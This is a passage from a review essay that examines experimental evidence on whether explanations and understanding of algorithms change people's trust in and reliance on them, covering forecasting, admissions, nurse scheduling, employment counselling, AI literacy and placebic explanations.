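Comprehension rose significantly in every version except the black box with fixed examples. (Cheng and colleagues write that all four versions raised it, but their own statistics do not support this for that one.) The best version added almost three correct answers but took each person about seven minutes longer. Trust hardly changed, and the largest difference from the control group, about a quarter of a point, was not significant. People's trust also did not depend on how well they had understood the algorithm.

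Participants' comments help explain why. One participant thought the algorithm was reliable because it considered many factors, but was still "uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others wanted to make their case to an admissions officer, or thought that a person would allow for exceptions. A bar chart of weights doesn't resolve these objections, however well people understand it, and if anything confirms that the algorithm only adds up weights.

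The hidden variable names may have complicated the result. Some participants said they could not fully trust an algorithm with mystery variables in it, and one complained that these variables carried a lot of weight. Cheng and colleagues reply that the main comparison is unaffected because every group saw the unnamed variables. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because participants with the better explanations were best placed to notice how much those variables mattered. Hiding the names could therefore have cancelled out some of the trust that the explanations would otherwise have produced.

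Trust is also a weak measure of reliance in this experiment, because participants had no decision to make in which they could follow or overrule the algorithm. They were judging an algorithm that makes decisions about people, much as an applicant would.

*Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) addresses a problem much closer to the stock planner's. Analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer, forecast sales with simple methods. The company was interested in more complex models, but it was hard to persuade the analysts and their superiors to adopt a black box, even one that performed better. Badly wrong forecasts were especially hard to defend, so Lucic and colleagues designed an explanation for large errors and tested it on 75 practitioners and researchers.

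The model was a tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees, and it predicted each store's monthly sales from 45 inputs. When a forecast was badly wrong, a program picked out the inputs that had mattered most to that forecast. It replaced their values with randomly chosen, more ordinary ones, and kept the altered cases in which the error shrank to a normal size. The "reasonable range" for each input was everything within one standard deviation of its average in those cases. In one example, a store had spent about 18,160 on advertising, and the reasonable range was 8,290 to 15,322. The user saw a short table of these inputs, each with its actual value, its reasonable range and whether sales tended to rise or fall as it increased.

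People who saw these tables correctly answered 81.1 percent of the objective questions, which asked them to predict the model's output or to say how the inputs would have to change to produce a different one. Compared with a control group, they also reported a significantly better understanding of why the model makes large errors. But they did not trust the model significantly more and were not significantly more willing to support its deployment.

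This is good evidence that an explanation can do what its designers intended and still not persuade people. It is weaker evidence about comprehension in general. The comparison with the control group measured how well people felt they understood the model, and people learned only about the model's failures, which was unlikely to make them want to use it. The explanations also came after the true sales were known, so participants had no live forecast to accept or reject.

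### Explanations that people did not take in

An explanation may fail to change people's decisions because they never understood it, or because they understood it and decided as they would have without it. The participants who saw the two-input formula in Experiment 1 understood it, since they could predict the model's output, so a clearer version of the formula would probably not have changed their decisions. If people have not read an explanation, a shorter or more visible one might still work.

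Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to study how the presentation of an explanation affects trust, and came across the problem of unread explanations by accident. Participants used data on fifteen university students to predict whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI system's suggestion and decided again. Some saw no explanation. Others saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the suggestion, shown by highlighting in the data, a bar chart or text.

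To catch people who were not paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the wrong answer. 87 percent of the participants who got this test missed the instruction, even though they had passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8 percent of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

People seem to have skipped explanations they didn't need, rather than ignoring explanations altogether. The hidden instruction came with the easiest student in the set, for whom everyone's first answer already matched the system's, and Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well. People took about twice as long over their second decision when the system disagreed with them. Skipping unneeded explanations was a sensible way to get through fifteen cases, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took their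 time.

Explanations appeared to raise reliance anyway. When the system disagreed with a person's first answer, the odds of the person switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting made no significant difference. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw a text explanation switched 76.7 percent of the time when the system was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

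Part of the difference in switching could come from how Spillner and colleagues collected the data, in two rounds. People who saw no explanation or the highlighting took part in the first round, where the researchers had fixed the system's suggestions in advance. People who saw text or a bar chart took part in the second, where the suggestions came from a real linear classifier. The researchers also didn't test whether participants understood the explanations. Still, it looks as if an explanation can change what people do even when they haven't read it closely. If so, a rise in reliance is weak evidence of comprehension.

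Those participants were paid volunteers working through cases that did not affect them. Professionals might read more carefully. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 hospital staff, made up of twelve ward managers or their assistants and four nurses. The staff used a prototype in which a deep-learning model forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and a set of rules turns the forecasts into suggested changes to the shift plan.

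Each participant saw two sets of six suggestions and could accept or decline each one. In one set, every suggestion came with a brief reason, such as reducing overstaffing. On average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of the six without. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.75 out of 7 with reasons and 5.69 without. Neither difference was significant.

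Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. When the screen showed reasons, the median share of time they spent looking at the suggestions and reasons rose from 18.8 to 23.7 percent, while the share they spent looking at the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 percent. Rollwagen and colleagues take this as a sign that people used the reasons as reassurance instead of checking the plan. That may be so, but the reasons also gave people more to read, which would by itself reduce the share of time left for the plan.

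In interviews, eleven participants called the reasons meaningful and useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But as a group, participants accepted almost the same number of suggestions with or without the reasons. Three had not noticed the reasons. Both kinds of failure seem to have contributed to this result, but we can't tell how much each did because nobody tested how well participants understood the reasons.

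In another part of the same study, people more clearly failed to take in the information they were given. The forecasts came with a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was less certain. Participants scored 0.38 out of 1 when asked to find the days on which the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, compared with 0.94 when asked to find the days that needed action. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even when a note explained how to read it. Participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the band was present.

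### Lay participants, low stakes and small samples

Most participants in these experiments were lay people. About 70 percent of those in the admissions study said they knew little or nothing about algorithms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts might behave differently. The studies of retail forecasts and nurse scheduling partly address this concern, since they included people who do such work for a living. However, the retail study measured attitudes to the model instead of decisions, and the nursing study measured decisions but didn't test whether people understood the reasons behind the advice, so neither shows what a professional does on a real case after passing a test on the model.

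The stakes were also low. Participants in the apartment experiments received a flat fee, so a bad estimate didn't reduce their pay. It is hard to say whether higher stakes would make people rely on a model more or less. Someone with money to lose might study the formula harder and use it better. But three of the hospital staff distrusted the scheduling advice because of the harm a mistake could do in a hospital, and understanding the advice would not reduce that harm.

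The tasks may also have been too easy. Most people have some idea of what makes an apartment expensive or a student likely to drop out, so they can form a view without the model. In a harder task they might depend more on an explanation. The models were mostly simple too. None of the five studies used a language model, which can explain itself in fluent prose and answer follow-up questions, so the findings should not be extended to such systems. But the results do rule out the idea that people automatically rely on a model more when they understand it better. If that were true, the effect should have appeared in the apartment experiments, where the formula was short, people had shown they could use it, and following the model would have made them more accurate.

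The remaining objection is that "no significant effect" does not mean "no effect". It is stronger against some studies than others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues planned Experiment 1 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in deviation of $50,000, about a third of the average deviation of roughly $150,000. The finished experiment was more precise than planned. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from about $10,000 closer to the model to about $20,000 further away. A large increase in reliance is therefore very unlikely, since even a $10,000 change is small next to the average deviation.

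The same calculation for weight of advice in Experiment 3 gives a range from about −0.02 to 0.10. A rise of 0.10 would mean that people moved an extra tenth of the way towards the model's prediction, which some organisations might well find worthwhile. Showing that an effect is too small to matter requires an equivalence test, not just a non-significant difference.

The smaller studies are much less conclusive. In the admissions experiment, the best explanation could have raised or lowered trust by about half a point on the seven-point scale without the researchers detecting it. With 16 participants, the nurse-scheduling study could easily have missed a useful increase in acceptance. Acceptance also had limited room to rise, since people already accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions when they were given no reasons.

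Even when the average effect is precisely estimated at zero, an explanation can lead some people to follow a model more and others to follow it less. After seeing the apartment formula, one participant may find it reasonable and follow it more closely, while another may notice that it doesn't use the number of bedrooms and follow it less.

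## Why understanding a model can make people use it less

In the apartment experiments, people who could see the simple formula and predict its output relied on the model about as much as people given a black box. In some other experiments, an explanation made people rely on a model less. This may be because they find the method too simple, disagree with the model's reasons, or stop seeing AI as close to magic. Only the first account is supported by experiments in which reliance fell.

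### Disappointment with a simple method

Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, started from a program they had built for a large equipment manufacturer to recommend which spare parts to keep in stock. The company explained the program's method to its planners, expecting them to follow the recommendations more closely. The planners seemed to like the explanation, but nobody knew whether they did so.

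Haubitz and colleagues surveyed students in an operations management class. Of the 450 who answered, 94.9 percent said they would want to know how an algorithm worked if it advised them on a management decision. In the same class, 541 students chose spare parts for bicycle repairs. Each of the fifteen parts had a weight and a probability of being needed, and the total weight was limited. An algorithm ranked the parts by probability divided by weight and picked from the top until it reached the limit. For example, a part with a 12 percent chance of being needed and a weight of 2 kilograms scores 6, so the algorithm picks it before a part with a 20 percent chance and a weight of 5 kilograms, which scores 4. The algorithm found the best selection for every set of parts in the experiment, although this method does not always do so.

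All the students saw the algorithm's selection, and 238 also got an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Students without the explanation followed the algorithm's selection exactly in 76.9 percent of cases, and students with it did so 7.6 percentage points less often. Students who got the explanation also rated the algorithm as less competent and less reliable, but they did not find it easier to understand (5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for students without the explanation). It is therefore unclear whether the explanation reduced reliance by improving understanding.

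The main experiment is more informative because its explanations did make people feel they understood the algorithm better. 509 online workers saw charts of the demand for ten products over ten periods and forecast the eleventh. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts, which were the same for everyone, and could revise their own. They were paid more if they were accurate. One group learned nothing about the algorithm. Another learned that it took the average of the ten periods. The last group learned that it was a neural network, a program that picks up patterns from examples, and that it had learned from 100,000 similar demand histories. This group also got the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts.

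| What people learned about the algorithm | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Weight of advice | Average error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 0.493 | 111 |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 0.365 | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 0.556 | 107 |

People who learned about the average felt they understood the algorithm very well, but they gave its advice much less weight than people who learned nothing (p < 0.001). People who learned about the neural network gave the same advice slightly more weight (p = 0.019). Ignoring the average was a mistake because it was the best available forecast for this kind of demand. Anyone who copied it would have had an error of 66 units.

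Haubitz and colleagues think people expected something more sophisticated. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, most described a set of equations or a step-by-step procedure, and only 14 percent described a single formula or piece of logic. An average may well disappoint someone who expects a set of equations. People who learned about the average did expect less value from the advice, but this statistically accounted for less than half of the fall in weight of advice (about 0.05 of 0.13).

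Participants who got an explanation also rated whether the algorithm was complex enough for the task. Among those who thought it too simple, each further point toward "too simple" on the seven-point scale was associated with a weight of advice about 0.15 lower. Those who thought it too complex did not rely on it significantly less. But participants gave these ratings after their final forecasts, so some may have called the algorithm too simple in order to justify having ignored it.

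More than one experiment has found this fall in reliance. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020) had already reported in *Keep It Mystic?* that when a simple forecasting algorithm was explained to people, they understood it better but used its advice less and made less accurate forecasts.

The 2021 working paper concluded that explaining a simple algorithm makes people use its advice less, and explaining a complex one makes them use it more. The published version, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), concluded that what matters is whether the person thinks the algorithm is complex enough for the task, "not the algorithm itself." The earlier conclusion alone could easily mislead a company into hiding its simple models and showing off its complex ones.

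The published version adds a second forecasting experiment, in which participants learned at the start that demand fluctuated randomly around a constant level. Anyone who knows this can see why an average is a sensible forecast. The complex algorithm was now a linear regression that checked the data for a trend. People who got an explanation of the average again reported better understanding than people who got none (6.22 compared with 5.05), but this time the weight of advice was similar in all the groups. This suggests that telling people about the forecasting problem can prevent the disappointment. The evidence is indirect because the two experiments were more than a year apart with different participants, and participants weren't randomly assigned to learn about the demand or not.

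The published version also reports that, in the first experiment, people who knew that the algorithm took an average ignored its advice completely in 42 percent of their decisions, compared with 23 percent for those who knew nothing about it. So their lower average use of the advice comes mostly from people dismissing it, rather than from everyone trusting it a little less.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no such fall in use with their apartment-price formula, even though it was very simple and had only two inputs. One possible reason is that the number of bathrooms and the floor area seem a reasonable basis for a price, and most people would not know how to weight them, whereas almost anyone can take an average.

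### Disagreement with the model's reasons

People can also accept a model's general method but object to how it treats a particular fact. Suppose the stock planner sees that a planned price cut lowered the recommended number of handbags. She believes price cuts sell more bags, so a recommendation of fourteen that had looked plausible now looks like a mistake. The model might still be right, for instance if the company mostly cuts the price of bags that have stopped selling.

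Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied this kind of conflict in a public employment service in the European Union. Its counsellors must judge how likely each newly registered person is to stay unemployed for a year or more. Between October 2019 and June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's rating of this risk (low, medium or high) and could keep it or replace it with their own. At three randomly chosen centres, the 79 counsellors also saw the six factors that contributed most to the rating. These came from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one changes it, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs. The 77 counsellors at the other centres saw no explanation.

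Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs about unemployment from how they adjusted the model's ratings at the centres without explanations, rather than by asking them. Counsellors there tended to lower the rating for people with a college education, but the model tended to associate a college education with a higher risk. College education was the only factor on which the researchers found a clear conflict.

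They then looked at 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk and checked who was still unemployed a year later. Final judgments were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate at the centres with explanations. When the explanation listed college education as a reason for the high rating, accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points. Most of that further drop came from cases where the counsellor had overruled the model.

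Wan and colleagues argue that the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the factor they disagreed with and away from other relevant facts about the person. This is plausible, but the study did not measure attention or report whether counsellors overruled the model more often when they saw the conflicting factor. Perhaps counsellors overruled it just as often, but in the wrong cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing people a factor they disagree with can lead to worse decisions, but only suggestive evidence that it makes them rely on the model less.

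With only six job centres, differences between them could also have influenced the results. Differences in how counsellors dealt with graduates might explain why accuracy fell most when college education was on the list, though differences in their general skill would not.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, looked at how confident counsellors were in their final ratings and identified the seven factors that best predicted those ratings. Counsellors were 0.28 points more confident on a five-point scale when at least four of the six factors in an explanation were among those seven than when none were, after allowing for the same difference at the centres without explanations. Agreeing with the reasons seems to have reassured counsellors, whether or not the rating was right.

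Explanations could also make counsellors more confident in overruling the model. Those who raised a rating were about 0.27 points more confident if the explanation listed at least two factors that usually led counsellors to raise ratings. Those who lowered a rating were also more confident, though by a smaller amount, if the explanation listed factors that usually led counsellors to lower ratings, such as college education.

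That last result seems to conflict with the 2024 paper, in which counsellors were less confident about overruling a high rating if the explanation mentioned college education. This may be because the 2024 result covers only high ratings, where the explanation presents college education as a reason for greater risk. In other cases, the explanation could present college education as a reason for lower risk, which would support the counsellor's own view.

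People may also be too sure that they have found a fault in a model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting" in their study of the fashion company Tapestry.

### Loss of wonder

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) argue in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that AI, like a magic trick, is less impressive once people know how it works. For example, someone who knows little about AI may think that a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, and be amazed that a machine has one. Someone who knows more can explain the prediction as pattern matching.

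In four surveys by Tully and colleagues, 64 to 74 percent of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, not less. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

Tully and colleagues tested the idea in seven studies. The first compared 27 countries and found that people in countries with more AI expertise were less positive about AI products. In the other six, individuals took a multiple-choice test about AI with 17 or 25 questions.

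| Study | Participants | Measure | Change for each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person, 5 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Attitude to AI products (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
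| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person, 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preference for AI over a person, tasks that seem to need human qualities (1 to 7) | −0.12 |
| 7 | (same study) | The same, for tasks that do not | +0.08 |

Some of these links are very small. In Study 5, a person who scored one standard deviation above average on the test was about 0.1 points less positive on the seven-point scale than someone with an average score. In Study 4, the difference was nearly half a point.

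In Study 7, some participants considered tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. Others considered tasks from the same fields that don't seem to need them, such as checking the outlet's facts and sources. People who knew less about AI were keener to have it write the opinion piece but less keen to have it check facts. This reversal fits the theory well, since few people would find fact-checking magical. It is harder to explain if people who know less about AI simply agree with anything positive about it.

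Tully and colleagues also asked people whether AI seemed magical, for example "like wizardry". People who knew less about AI agreed more, and those who agreed more were keener to use it. In Study 4, seeing AI as magical accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link between knowing less about AI and being more willing to use it. People who knew less do not seem to have been keener because they expected more of AI or worried less about it, since in Study 5 they thought it less capable and feared it more.

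These findings don't show that teaching people about AI would make them use it less. Tully and colleagues measured knowledge without trying to change it, and they call for research on the effects of AI education. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in ways that surveys can't fully adjust for. In addition, the studies concern knowledge of AI in general, not understanding of one model. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be unable to predict a particular model's output, while participants in the apartment experiments could learn a two-input formula without knowing anything else about AI.

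The one study of self-reported past use is also less clear than it looks. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data from Study 3 and confirmed the overall link, but found that it came mainly from four less common kinds of tool: image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. The estimated chance of not having used such a tool in the past six months rose from 50 percent for people with very low test scores to 82 percent for people with very high ones. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27 to 35 percent. The link for writing assistants was significant with the adjustments that Tully and colleagues had used, but not after adjusting for age, income and several other characteristics.

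The data are better evidence about first use than about retention. People who knew less about AI had tried more kinds of tool, but they did not clearly use the most popular kind more often. Inouzhe Valdes also warns that mistakes in people's reports of their own use could distort the link if those mistakes are correlated with test scores. Careless answering could easily cause this, because people who click at random will do badly on the test and also report using tools they have never opened. The effect would be largest for the less common tools, which most people have never used.

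Other researchers have found the opposite link. Na, Liu and Yan (2026), in *A double-edged impact of AI literacy*, found in a survey of 441 consumers that those with higher AI literacy were more willing to use both chatbots and medical AI. They read most earlier studies as finding a positive link too. Their analysis suggests that more literate people see greater risks in chatbots but also greater benefits to society, and that the benefits influence them more. The review *Artificial intelligence in nursing* describes a survey of 205 nursing students in which AI literacy correlated with positive attitudes to AI, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.52.

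Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure literacy. Tully and colleagues used questions with right and wrong answers, whereas the nursing students rated their own abilities. Self-ratings are closer to a measure of how well people feel they understand AI, and people who like AI may well think they are good with it. Different kinds of knowledge could also have different effects. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood AI ethics better found uses of AI less acceptable, while people who often used generative AI found them more acceptable.

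### When to expect lower use, and when it is reasonable

People are most likely to be disappointed by a model when they could do its calculation themselves and don't know enough about the problem to see why it works. People need firm views of their own to disagree with a model, so disagreement should be more common among experienced counsellors or stock planners than among people new to a task. A short list of factors also gives experienced people something specific to object to. Loss of wonder seems more likely to affect whether people try a chatbot or an image generator than whether a planner follows a sales forecast, because the forecast probably never seemed magical.

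Whether people are right to rely on a model less depends on what they have learned about it. A planner who learns that the model ignores public holidays has a good reason not to follow it in a holiday week. Someone who used a chatbot for advice because they mistakenly thought it felt empathy may still have good reasons to use it after learning otherwise.

The people who gave less weight to the average in the first forecasting experiment also had some reason to. Nobody had told them that demand was stable, and an average of ten periods would have been a poor forecast if demand had been rising. They had also learned that the algorithm used only the ten numbers they could already see. The neural network had been trained on 100,000 other histories, so it made sense to give it more weight, even though its forecasts turned out to be the same. Their mistake was to think they could beat an average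 by looking at the chart. They could not easily have discovered this during the experiment, because they saw the actual demand only at the end.

The counsellors were in a similar position. A counsellor who knows that a graduate has two job interviews next week has information that the model lacks, and should use it. A general belief that graduates find work quickly is a much weaker reason to overrule a model that has learned from past cases. The counsellors got no feedback on whether their judgments were correct, so they had little chance of learning that the belief was misleading them.

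## Explanations that do raise use, and whether understanding is the reason

An explanation can also lead people to follow a model more, but not necessarily because they understand it better. The explanation may have reassured them without teaching them anything, or convinced them that the model works well.

### Positive results with art, jokes and skin cancer

*The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) studied a program that recommends artworks from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. The museum's experts had labelled each work with its artist, period, themes and materials. Users rated some works, and the program recommended others with similar labels. Sixty participants used it to choose six works for a short talk about their taste in art. Nineteen of them had a "why?" link under each recommendation, which opened a list of the labels that the work shared with works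 they had liked. Another 19 saw the program's confidence, as a percentage, that each work would interest them, and 22 saw neither.

The median number of recommended works among the six was two for people with the "why?" link and one for people with neither feature (p = 0.013, one-sided). The percentages made no significant difference. So the explanation raised reliance but didn't make people keener on the program itself. Cramer and colleagues asked participants to imagine being offered a free print from a part of the collection they had not seen. They could pick from three works the program recommended or spend two minutes paging through a catalogue. Ten of the 19 people with the link chose the program, as did 11 of the 22 with neither feature. Trust in the program was not significantly higher with the link either.

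The reported rise in reliance may be too large. Cramer and colleagues excluded 22 of their 82 participants, for reasons that included never opening a "why?" link. This rule could only remove people from the group that had the links, and people who ignore explanations may well be less interested in the recommendations too.

Cramer and colleagues measured both how well people understood the program and how well they thought they understood it. They had participants describe how the program worked, and scored the descriptions of 21 people for accuracy. The "why?" link raised both actual and perceived understanding. But the two were unrelated among those 21 people (a correlation of 0.005), so people who thought they understood the program better did not tend to describe it more accurately.

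Feeling that they understood the program doesn't seem to be why people took more recommendations, since Cramer and colleagues found no link between the two. People who felt they understood the program did tend to trust it more and were more likely to let it choose the print, but the explanation hadn't increased trust or the likelihood of letting the program choose. Comprehension could still be the reason, but a sample of 21 is too small to settle this.

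The explanations may also have improved the recommendations. Some participants noticed from the "why?" lists that liking one piece of Asian art brought them more of it, so to get more variety they rated some Asian works lower than they otherwise would have. If this worked, they were choosing from a better set than people without explanations. Understanding would then have raised reliance by helping people train the program, without making them more willing to accept any given recommendation.

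In 2019, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, in *Making sense of recommendations*, compared a recommender system with human recommenders at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. According to *It's No Joke*, a short article about the research, they used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The system predicted better than strangers, friends or family did, yet people were averse to relying on it. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand. That belief is about felt understanding, which may be mistaken, since someone can be sure they know how a friend picks jokes for them and be wrong.

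Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found evidence that people similarly overestimate how well they understand what doctors do. They ran five preregistered experiments with a total of 2,699 people. In the first, people rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, wrote out the steps, and then rated their understanding again. The average rating for the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52 out of 7, while the rating for the algorithm fell only from 3.99 to 3.83.

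In two later experiments, some participants saw a simple diagram of how the algorithm, or the doctor, decides whether a mole is risky. One version showed the algorithm comparing a photo of the mole with two libraries, one of harmless moles and one of cancerous moles. Felt understanding of the algorithm was 4.20 without a diagram and 5.71 with one in the first experiment, and 4.50 and 5.92 in the second. Willingness to use a service that relied on the algorithm was 4.61 without a diagram and 5.31 with one in the first experiment, and 4.66 and 5.49 in the second.

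These effects are substantial, and they are among the best evidence that an explanation can make people more willing to use a model. But the researchers measured how well people felt they understood the algorithm, not how well they actually understood it. The diagrams also gave people a reason to think the algorithm was accurate, for example by showing that it checks a mole against libraries of known cases. And people who saw a diagram rated their understanding before and after seeing it, which may have given them a good idea of what the researchers hoped to find.

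Even in these results, felt understanding didn't fully explain willingness to use the algorithm. With the diagrams, people rated their understanding of the algorithm within a quarter of a point of their understanding of the doctor in both experiments. In one experiment they were also about as willing to use the algorithm as the doctor (5.31 and 5.32), but in the other they were more than half a point less willing (5.49 and 6.07).

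Cadario and colleagues also tested an explanation outside the laboratory. Google showed people searching the web two versions of an advertisement for a skin-cancer app, 14,013 times in all. One version said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. The second version nearly doubled the click rate, from 3.29 percent to 6.36 percent. But a click only opens the app's page in an app store, so it doesn't measure whether people used the app or what they understood. The longer advertisement may just have made the app sound more thorough.

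### How much of the effect passes through understanding

Cadario and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to use medical algorithms partly because the algorithms seem hard to understand, and that a brief explanation reduces this reluctance by making them seem easier to understand. This is a claim of mediation, meaning that the explanation changes understanding, which then changes use.

To estimate mediation through comprehension, researchers need two numbers. One, *a*, is how much the explanation raises comprehension. The other, *b*, is how much use rises with each unit of comprehension when the explanation stays the same. Multiplying them gives the part of the effect that passes through comprehension. Whatever is left over, *d*, got there by other routes:

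total effect on use = *a* × *b* + *d*

Suppose an explanation raises comprehension among stock planners by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of comprehension raises weight of advice by 0.1. The explanation then raises weight of advice by only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 through comprehension. If a planner would have sent eight handbags and the model recommends fourteen, the gap is six, so this effect moves her order by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 of a handbag. If her weight of advice rose by 0.20 in total, the other 0.15 came from something other than comprehension, such as reassurance.

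An explanation can therefore improve comprehension a good deal, and comprehension can affect use, without anyone noticing a difference in what planners send to the shops. The apartment experiments don't rule out an effect of this size. The data from Experiment 3 fitted differences in weight of advice from about −0.02 to 0.10, and 0.05 is well inside that range.

The weak point in most mediation analyses is *b*, the estimated effect of understanding on use. Researchers can assign explanations at random, so *a*, the effect of explanations on understanding, rests on a fair comparison. Because they can't assign understanding itself, they estimate *b* by comparing people who ended up understanding the model with people who didn't, and these people probably differ in other ways. A conscientious participant may study the formula carefully and also take the model's advice seriously, which would make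 the estimate of *b* too large. An experienced planner may understand the model easily but also have firm views of her own, which would make it too small. Researchers can adjust for experience if they recorded it, but not for traits they didn't measure.

Felt understanding poses another problem, because people who have decided to follow a model may then say that they understand it. Cadario and colleagues guarded against this by asking about understanding before willingness, but the diagrams could still have affected willingness in other ways. In their two experiments, willingness to use the algorithm rose by about half a point for every point of felt understanding that the diagrams added. This ratio estimates *b* only if the diagrams affected willingness solely through felt understanding, which is in dispute.

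The calculation can be wrong even when both averages are correct. Suppose half the planners are newcomers, who learn a lot from the explanation (*a* = 1) but follow the model equally closely however well they understand it (*b* = 0). The other half are veterans, who already understand the model and learn nothing from the explanation (*a* = 0), but would follow the model more if they learned more about it (*b* = 0.2). The averages are still 0.5 and 0.1, so the calculation again gives 0.05. The true contribution of comprehension is zero, because only the newcomers learned anything, and learning more doesn't change how closely they follow the model.

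Haubitz and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to attribute about 0.05 of the 0.13 fall in weight of advice to lower expectations of a simple average, and their calculation has the same weakness. A mediation analysis can make it more or less plausible that explanations affect use by changing understanding, but it is much weaker evidence than the randomised comparison it usually accompanies.

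### Explanations without content

If explanations work by reassuring people, an explanation that contains no information should work too. The idea goes back to an experiment by Langer, in which a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60 percent of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 percent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent if the researcher gave the empty reason of having to make copies.

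*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended salad for lunch, but she disliked salad and preferred to eat something else as long as it did not affect the result too much. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group was told that the app used those details to work out things like her minimum calorie intake, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

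| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The empty explanation did as well as the real one. It also raised felt understanding, although it contained nothing to understand. This is a good reason not to treat felt understanding as a sign that an explanation has taught people something.

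The result for the salad is less certain. With ten people in each group, a gap as large as zero versus four would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanation also contained a relevant claim, that the mother would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This claim matters a great deal because she is willing to eat salad if the alternative is much worse. All four people who chose the salad after reading the empty explanation said they wanted the best result for her, and the four who chose it after a real explanation mentioned the app's high certainty. Both groups seem to have acted on a claim about how good the recommendation was.

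Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, compared a real explanation with an empty one. Thirty-seven teenagers solved maths exercises on a website that recommended what to try next. Twelve saw the real explanation, which gave the number of attempts they would probably need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another 12 read only that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation, and the other 13 saw no explanation. Teenagers accepted more recommendations with the real explanation (p = 0.007) and with the empty one (p = 0.039) than with none, though the tests were one-sided and the groups were very small.

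The empty explanation did not significantly raise trust, however, and some of the teenagers noticed that it was empty. One asked for an extensive explanation of why it was better to solve this exercise. These findings fit poorly with the reassurance account, which implies that people should feel better about a system before they follow it more. Perhaps any sentence next to a recommendation draws attention to it. The recommendations were also easy to accept, since a badly chosen exercise did very little harm.

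Other experiments found the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs were winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI system. Fewer people followed the advice when it came with a bogus explanation, meaning one that sounds plausible but doesn't reflect how the system works. Ooge and colleagues mention an image-recognition experiment in which meaningless explanations made people think the system was less accurate.

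Reassurance may therefore raise use, but not reliably. It is clearer that when an experiment compares a real explanation with none, any difference could come from the mere presence of an explanation. Eiband and colleagues suggest adding a group that gets an empty explanation, so that researchers can measure what the content adds.

### Seeing how well the model performs

People deciding whether to trust a model can look at how it works or at how its past predictions turned out. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared these two kinds of information in experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated how likely couples who had met through speed dating were to want a second date. They then saw an AI system's prediction for each couple and could revise their estimates.

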